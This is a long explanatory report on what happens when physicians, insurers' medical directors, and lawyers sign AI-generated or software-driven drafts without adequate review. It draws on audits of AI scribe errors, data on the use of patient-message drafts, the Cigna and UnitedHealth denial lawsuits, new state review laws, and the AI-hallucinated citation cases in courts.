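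People can trust AI too much or too little. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 study by the team that ran the Pakistani trial, tested whether this could be improved. Physicians trained to use AI again received six cases, three with wrong AI recommendations. Half of the 72 participants also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had the same training and the same faulty advice, so at least part of the problem was that physicians without this extra information did not know which answers to doubt.

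## What happens when clinicians sign AI-written notes and messages?

In most of the experiments on AI drafts and advice, researchers planted the errors, but in a working clinic nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong. Many of the drafts that clinicians now sign are visit notes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. Others are replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's online portal. Clinicians keep most of the text in the notes but discard most of the replies.

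### From the conversation to the signed note

The clinician gets the patient's consent and starts a recording. Software transcribes the conversation, and a language model condenses the transcript into a standard note with the patient's history, examination findings, an assessment and a plan. The clinician is supposed to read the draft and correct it. Once she signs the note, it becomes part of the patient's record.

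An error can enter at any of these steps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran test consultations through three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later doctor who trusted the note could withhold it from a patient who needed it.

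The clinician who asked the question is well placed to catch this, because she heard the answer. But GAO warns that some scribes may not store the recording or the transcript, so she may have only her memory to check against. Memory also fades over a day of appointments. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated AI-drafted notes from their own visits. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter came more than 21 hours after.

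A clinician's signature on an AI-written note means different things to different readers. In the record, it marks the note as her own account of what the patient said, what she found and what she decided. An insurer takes it as confirmation that she did the work described. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) as done in clinic that day, when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. A clinic that billed from that note would charge for a test nobody had done. The next doctor assumes that the medicines, doses and allergies are right, though the signer may have concentrated on the complaint that brought the patient in.

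*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how errors in an AI-written note can spread. The note is copied into later notes, summarized in referrals, and used as input by other AI tools. A wrong dose can reappear in the next medication list. The people who read these later documents were usually not at the visit, so if the scribe leaves out that the patient was short of breath, the next clinician may not know it was discussed. Copying and pasting spread errors through medical records long before AI, but AI scribes are a new source of errors.

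Patients, however, were at the visit and can check some facts in the note, such as whether they are allergic to aspirin, even if they cannot judge everything in a treatment plan. Good Morning America describes a visit at which the doctor showed the patient the AI summary before she left, and she could read the note again at home.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Four audits from 2025 and 2026 used different methods. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors compare 450 AI-written notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of mock consultations. In Taylor's pilot, physicians rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how 20 province-approved products performed on recordings of two simulated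 visits. Fox and colleagues had an AI model look for errors in 565 notes and rate their importance. Two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, then tried to refute the suspected errors rated medium or high.

| Audit | Invented content | Omissions | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 44% of inventions, 17% of omissions |
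| Taylor | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | In 5.3% of notes |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 9 of 20 products | 17 of 20 products | Not reported |
| Fox and colleagues | 29% of errors found | 15.4% of notes | 77% of errors found |

These rows mostly count different things. The 1.47% invention rate is per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences, so the rate per note is much higher. The doctors in the Asgari study found about one serious invention for every five notes and two serious omissions for every three. An invented statement was more likely to be serious than an omission, but omissions were much more common, so serious omissions outnumbered serious inventions by more than three to one.

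Asgari and her colleagues, who have ties to a scribe vendor, pooled results from 18 versions of their system, some much worse than others. When only the instructions changed between two versions, serious omissions across 25 notes fell from 24 to 10, and serious inventions fell from four to one. One change was an instruction to write "unknown" when the transcript lacked some information. Another version produced 25 serious inventions in 25 notes. A vendor's update could therefore change how much checking the notes need without the clinician noticing.

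The Davis physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, the 7,545 notes the scribe drafted in two months included about 400 with a serious error, or 13 per physician. This estimate may be too low, because physicians could not report errors they missed.

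Fox and colleagues, who did not rely on the signer to notice errors, found at least one error in 31.3% of notes. One AI scribe halved a dose of paracetamol, and two recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The scribes had no access to patient records, which might supply names and other details in practice. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of notes with errors falls to 24.8%.

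The standard of review affects these error rates at least as much as the scribe does. Fox and colleagues had told their AI reviewers to reject a suspected error whenever they could justify rejecting it. When they loosened this instruction for one reviewer, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of suspected errors instead of 9.3%. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates without knowing how each vendor counted errors may learn nothing about which product is safer.

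Two clinicians checked a sample of the findings. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the AI reviewers had confirmed, but they also judged all 13 that the reviewers had rejected to be genuine. The AI reviewers may have been too strict. The clinicians may also have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. If so, their check shared some of the weakness of the sign-offs it was meant to inform.

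Automated checking also has trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, in which an AI system assessed the conclusions of synthetic radiology reports. The system confused missing findings with unsupported statements, which radiologists treated as separate problems.

The Ontario results are the crudest because they rest on only two test visits, but they concern products that public buyers had already approved. Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the evaluation's 530 points, with no minimum, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. The vendors also produced their notes without the evaluators watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser reports an objection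 from Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, that the tests date from 2024 and models have improved since. They probably have, but Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes in August 2026 and still found wrong drugs and doses.

Clinicians' own notes are flawed too. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a human-written note contains on average at least one error and four omissions. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, raters found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The Hospitalist reports that human notes scored higher than AI notes on every measure of quality in five simulated cases. For a patient with back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. That scale is unreliable, though. In an earlier study, two raters' scores for the same emergency department notes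 barely correlated. On balance, unreviewed AI drafts seem worse than notes people write with care. These audits do not show whether signed AI notes are worse than the ones busy clinicians used to write.

### What clinicians change before they sign

The scribe's vendor could measure how much the final version differed from the draft for 960 notes in the Davis pilot. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Editing varied widely among physicians, with one changing 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%.

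The edit counts do not show whether physicians read the 143 notes they left unedited. Physicians found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the drafts they rated, so they could have read all 143 carefully and seen nothing to fix. They could also have signed all 143 without reading them, in which case about eight would contain a serious error if these drafts were like the rated ones. The health system is now studying how edits relate to the physicians' ratings, which may help to distinguish between these two explanations.

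Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, but in the 21 notes with editing data they typically changed about a third of the words. There were only three of these specialists, and the two sets of notes may differ. Still, they were most likely adjusting style and layout, and even extensive editing of that kind might leave a wrong dose in place.

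Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor general recommended that AI scribes require this confirmation. The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Some do. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician whom Glauser interviewed, always revises his drafts, and has corrected one that said a patient from Iran came from Iraq and another that said a patient who has two drinks a week was abstinent. But nobody has shown that all doctors always do this, and a compulsory click would not show it either, since every robo-signed affidavit at Bank of America also included a statement that the signer knew the facts.

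Regulators still rely on this review. In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that a scribe intended only to transcribe or summarize conversations for a clinician to review is not a medical device. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the objection that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess.

### Why most message drafts go unused

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the model. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found similar results at other hospitals. Use was 12% and 20% in two pilots. In a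 third pilot it was 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a follow-up that included nurses, and clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Clinicians ignored about four out of five drafts, which is strong evidence that they don't simply approve whatever the software gives them. This also limits what we can conclude from the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies, because in practice clinicians may never use most of the faulty drafts they receive.

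But a clinician can reject a draft for being too long or sounding nothing like her, without checking it against the patient's record. The few drafts she does use are probably the ones that match her first impression, so an error she would have made herself could easily get through. Some clinicians evidently do read the content. In one trial in the review, physicians kept the polite phrases from the drafts and rewrote the substance.

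Clinicians probably treat notes and replies so differently because a scribe's draft reports a conversation they have just had, while a draft reply is a guess at advice they have not yet given. They can often tell at once that they would say something else in the reply. A short reply is also quick to write from scratch, whereas discarding a scribe's draft means writing up the whole visit.

The model often has too little information to draft a good reply. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, an analysis of drafts for primary care, the model was given a patient's medications but not the notes from earlier visits. Its drafts were particularly weak on follow-up questions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that she might need to adjust her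 diet because of the medication, while a physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

That example comes from the university's account of *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected about 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used nearly all of them to train models, and tested the models on three sets totaling 700. A language model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written, counting missing content as something the clinician would have to add and extra content as something she would have to delete. Models without special training or instructions asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies.

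Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that clinicians would need to make 25% to 26% fewer edits with the best models. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce edits by a similar amount, 24%. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so much of the predicted editing reflects differences in judgment and style rather than mistakes by the AI. The method also assumes that a clinician would keep editing until the draft matched what she would have written herself, but in practice she might send a different reply that was good enough.

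The researchers did not time anyone, so the university goes beyond the study when it reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, suggests that a draft starts to save substantial time when the physician has to edit less than 30% of it, but he calls this a guess.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 patient messages. They thought replies from two models run by the hospital would need less editing than replies generated in Epic, a widely used records system. The hospital models' replies improved on Epic's most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness. So clinicians might use more of these drafts without the drafts being much more accurate.

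Unused drafts still take up time. The New York system generated one for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Professionals there replied 6.76% faster overall but took slightly more steps. In a trial that Hu and colleagues summarize, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages.

Some AI drafts already include a statement that a person has reviewed them. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* prints a 103-word draft that ends with a statement to the patient that a named person had "reviewed and edited" it. The physician's actual reply was 59 words long, so somebody did rewrite the draft in this case. But if the physician had sent the draft unread, the patient would have received that statement with it.

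### The benefits, and what nobody has measured about harm

Clinicians have good reasons to like AI scribes. Glauser cites a study of five American academic medical centers in which scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation for every eight hours of patient care. In another study, burnout among 263 physicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the drop the software caused. GAO cites a study in which documentation time fell by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. Haque told Glauser that he gets home half an hour earlier and can look at his patients while they talk.

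Message drafts can help even when they save no time. In one pilot reviewed by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used a fifth of the drafts and spent as long on messages as before, but reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. Having a draft to start from may make the work feel easier.

The time savings are hard to interpret without knowing how carefully clinicians checked the notes, because careless reading also saves time. A saving of 16 minutes over 20 patients is 48 seconds per patient, so one extra minute of checking per note would more than cancel it.

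Research on the benefits of AI scribes has also tended to leave out accuracy. Fox and colleagues describe a randomized trial of two scribes, with more than 48,000 visits in the groups that used them. The trial measured physicians' experience and asked them about errors in a survey, but it did not audit the notes.

These audits show that drafts contain errors that could harm patients. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, also in the review, about 7% of the AI replies were judged to carry a risk of severe harm or death if nobody corrected them. The audits did not track whether clinicians signed the errors, whether anyone later relied on them, or whether patients were worse off as a result. They also did not measure whether patients benefit from a doctor who is less tired and pays them more attention.

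Sorin and Klang want researchers to trace errors from the visit through the signed note into later referrals, orders and AI summaries. The study should include visits without an AI scribe, because human-written notes also contain errors. It would also need recordings of the visits, which some AI scribes may not keep.

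## How much review stands behind insurers' automated denials?

Unlike a doctor who signs an AI-written note of her own visit with a patient, a doctor who signs an insurer's denial has usually never met the patient. Her signature therefore adds little unless she has looked at the medical record. Lawsuits against two of the largest American insurers concern whether doctors made such decisions themselves or left them to software.

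### How an insurer decides

An insurer can decide whether to pay for treatment beforehand, when a doctor requests approval (prior authorization), or afterwards, when the bill arrives as a claim. During a long stay in a nursing facility, it also decides periodically whether to keep paying. It checks that the plan covers the service, and it can also judge whether the service is medically necessary, which roughly means that this patient needs it by accepted medical standards.

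A nurse typically screens the claim and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it, former executives told ProPublica. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. A patient can appeal to the insurer and then, under many plans, to an independent reviewer.

These rules usually require a doctor only for denials, so software can approve claims by itself. It can also pick out claims to deny, predict how long a patient will need care, or summarize the record for the doctor.

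### Cigna's PxDx

In 2010 Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, recruited Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, to find savings. His team listed which diagnoses Cigna would accept for each of a range of tests and procedures. If the diagnosis code on a claim did not match the procedure, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Cigna called this PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

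ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated the system in 2023. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former company doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It did so after its staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Spending a few hundred dollars to review each claim would have erased that saving.

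ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. It attributes the figure to internal company documents but does not show the calculation. The average implies about 100 hours of work in total. Cigna's monthly scorecards, which counted the PxDx cases each director handled, allow a separate check. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

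Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out each side's position, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative figure. It says that PxDx speeds up payment of correctly coded claims, and that directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Cigna as saying that the process runs only after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies the claim.

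Cigna does not mention the patient's medical record when it describes what its doctors look at. The software has already compared the procedure and the diagnosis with the policy, so a doctor who looks at the same things will nearly always reach the same result. She could catch a mistake in the list, but she would be unlikely to notice that a patient had an unusual reason for needing the test. The scorecards counted denials, so they do not show how often a director overruled the software. If directors almost never did, their signatures gave patients no information beyond the software's result.

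Muney defended the system by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. That is a reasonable argument for automating simple coverage rules but a poor one for putting a doctor's signature on the denials, because patients will assume the doctor considered their case.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received such a letter after a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called it medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor apparently did consult van Terheyden's records, but upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency, which he would have needed a test to document. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

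The account of Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, suggests that more careful review can catch serious errors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she checked cases nurses had prepared and found wrong names, body parts and diseases. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day corrected it and avoided an almost certain denial. She said that her bosses, who tracked how many minutes doctors spent on cases, put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster.

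### What the Cigna court has decided

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide on medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the algorithm to issue the denials. The judge replied that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm.

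At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish the 1.2 seconds as a fact. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not pointed to plan terms that entitled them to the money. The remaining dispute is mainly about how Cigna made its decisions. In principle, the plaintiffs could win even if every denial followed the coverage policy correctly.

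Three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, turned out not to have had their claims denied through PxDx. Cigna presented evidence that PxDx denials come with a distinctive letter, which these three had not received. Randall Rentsch did receive a letter that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned how Cigna used it only from ProPublica's article. Patients can evidently find it hard to tell who or what rejected their claim.

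According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, and two remain. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed there that the plaintiffs apply in October to represent everyone affected, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

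### What PxDx has to do with newer AI

PxDx is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, since it applies fixed rules to codes, though Cigna (2025) denies that it is one. It is much simpler than a language model. Anyone with the list can work out how it will handle a given claim, and a mistake in the list affects every matching claim in the same way. A language model can process the medical record, which PxDx never did, so it might identify circumstances that justify an exception. It might also fabricate or omit facts, and its errors can differ from patient to patient.

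PxDx therefore doesn't show how accurately newer AI judges medical necessity, but it is still relevant because a doctor can sign off on a batch of denials without reading them, whatever software produced them. AI could also make these unread approvals harder to detect. A vaguely worded form letter made van Terheyden suspicious, but a language model can write each patient a detailed explanation that refers to the patient's own record, even if no doctor has opened that record.

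### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The software in the UnitedHealth case is nH Predict, developed by the company's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving the hospital, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The patients in the case have Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, which is federal insurance mainly for people over 65.

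Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors' judgment.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average across patients. An average would allow exceptions, but an employee who approved a longer stay for one patient would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. A reviewer under such a target might read the whole file and still have little freedom to disagree with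 the software.

UnitedHealth objected to the plaintiffs' requests for information about how it developed and used nH Predict, saying they rested on a "faulty premise" because the tool does not make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves for later the question of whether it does. The order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but doctors applying a stricter policy could also have caused it.

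In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. It let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

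The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and what savings the company expected. It also covers performance reviews and discipline of the staff who recommended how much care patients should get, and oversight by the company's AI Review Board. The plaintiffs will not receive the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. That makes the tool's accuracy harder to study, but whether the company kept a contractual promise that physicians would decide depends more on how staff used the prediction than on how accurate it was.

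On September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their expert witnesses (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The amendment added a defense based on rates filed with regulators, and the plaintiffs had opposed it as more than a year late. Neither that ruling nor the earlier ones decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

### Appeals test only a few denials

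The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The second figure may not describe nH Predict, because PBS News Hour gives the same 0.2% for more than 49 million denials by insurers in 2021. Appeals seem to be much more common in Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee said that about one in five denials by Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were appealed, and that about 80% of those were overturned.

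For every 10,000 denials, these figures work out as follows.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as alleged | 20 | 18 | 9,980 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 1,200 | over 960 | 8,800 |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 2,000 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

If all the unappealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 were correct, about 10% of all denials were wrong. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure is over 80%. The same two assumptions give a range of 0.18% to 90% for nH Predict, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

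Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases and helpful doctors have more reason to try, which would make the reversal rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all denials. But people also give up because they are ill, confused by the denial letter, or facing a bill too small to justify the effort. Former Cigna employees said the company knew many patients would pay, and it expected only 5% to appeal PxDx denials. For the nerve test, a 5% appeal rate would leave about 16,900 of the 17,800 extra denials a year unchallenged.

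A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless, because the patient's doctor may have sent new information. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, as van Terheyden's case shows. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would need to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, using the full medical records. The high reversal rates are a good reason to do such a study.

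### Who must decide under the new laws

Both lawsuits rely heavily on promises in the insurers' own plan documents, which an insurer could rewrite. Laws on human review are harder to avoid. California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request as medically unnecessary. Its SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies this rule to insurers' use of AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not AI. The software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The person who decides must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

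Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Signing denials 50 at a time would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. Texas's SB 815 of 2025 bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". It is less clear whether a system partly makes the decision when its summary steers the doctor toward a denial.

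State laws generally do not govern employers' self-funded health plans, and federal rules largely displace them in Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, after Lokken's care ended, those federal rules have required insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review any decision to deny coverage on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, explained that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

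These rules specify who must decide and what they must consider, but proving compliance is harder. California's regulators can inspect the software, but that could only reveal a faulty rule, not whether a doctor opened the record. Stronger evidence would be a log of the documents the doctor opened, reasons that cite facts in them, and figures on how often the doctor overruled the software.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

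Traditional Medicare has required little prior authorization. CMS is testing more of it in WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to assess requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to overuse, including certain skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Providers who don't request authorization in advance have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays.

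The software can support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. After a refusal, the provider can add information and resubmit the request as often as needed. The clinician has a clearer role than under PxDx and reviews the request before treatment, when a mistake is easier to correct but can also delay care.

However, the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they can profit when a clinician they employ or contract with agrees with the software's recommendation to refuse. CMS assesses the companies' performance and can audit them, which may counteract that incentive. Savings and approval rates will not be enough to judge whether the clinicians' review works. CMS would also need to publish how often clinicians reject the software's recommendations to refuse, and have independent doctors review a random sample of the refusals.

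## What do court cases show about lawyers and judges who sign AI drafts?

Courts have produced the best public record of what happens when professionals sign AI drafts they have not checked, because a court filing cites sources that can be looked up by an opposing lawyer who wants to find fault with it. A patient who is denied coverage usually cannot tell how the insurer reached its decision.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he did so partly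 because they had defended the fakes instead of promptly correcting the record.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, requires a lawyer to sign every brief, motion and similar paper. By filing it, she certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation, and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports its legal claims. She also certifies that she is not filing it to harass anyone or cause delay. All of this is to the best of her knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". People without a lawyer sign for themselves and certify the same.

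A lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry and still misjudges the law has not broken the rule. Citing a case that does not exist almost certainly breaks it, because even a brief inquiry would have shown that the case was not real.

Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a ruling that a reasonable inquiry into citations requires lawyers to read the cases they cite. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) quotes a federal judge who tied the duty of inquiry to the moment the lawyer signs. Reviewing an earlier draft is therefore unlikely to be enough if someone changes the text afterwards.

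In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) issued guidance on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. *From Process to Evidence* explains that the ABA expects lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to verify its output as far as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who has already tested a tool may check less if the tests give her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The ABA also tells managers to set clear policies on AI use.

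*From Process to Evidence* objects that nobody has the figures a lawyer would need to decide how much less to check. Her good experience with an AI tool's summaries of short documents is weak evidence of how well it builds arguments from long ones, and the model behind the tool may change without her knowing. She can therefore formally comply without knowing how many errors her review misses.

Courts leave less room for judgment about citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". This stricter standard is easier to apply because a lawyer who has to read every cited case does not need to know the tool's error rate.

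### Counting the errors that somebody caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Its web page listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by October 10, an increase of about five a day. *From Process to Evidence* gives a total of over 2,293, without a date.

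The United States accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. By Vaquill's count, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October 12. People representing themselves appear in 885 American cases, and lawyers in 587.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 of the American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool, and about half of those named ChatGPT. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

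These figures do not show that a filing from a small firm is riskier than one from a large firm, because Pfefferkorn did not compare them with the share of all filings that small firms produce. But small firms have fewer people to check a draft and less money for research databases. The lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases.

The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate either. It includes a fake citation only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "somewhat chilling" that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught. The 361 decisions in 2026 would represent roughly 720 filings with fake material if courts discussed half of such filings, and over 7,000 if they discussed one in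 20. Nobody knows which is closer, or how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors.

The number of known cases varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases. Of the two main commercial databases of American law, Lexis had put warnings about unverified citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

The rapid growth also doesn't show whether lawyers as a group have become more careful, less careful or neither. More AI use produces more errors even if lawyers check as carefully as before, and *From Process to Evidence* cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Judges and opponents have probably also become more alert to errors.

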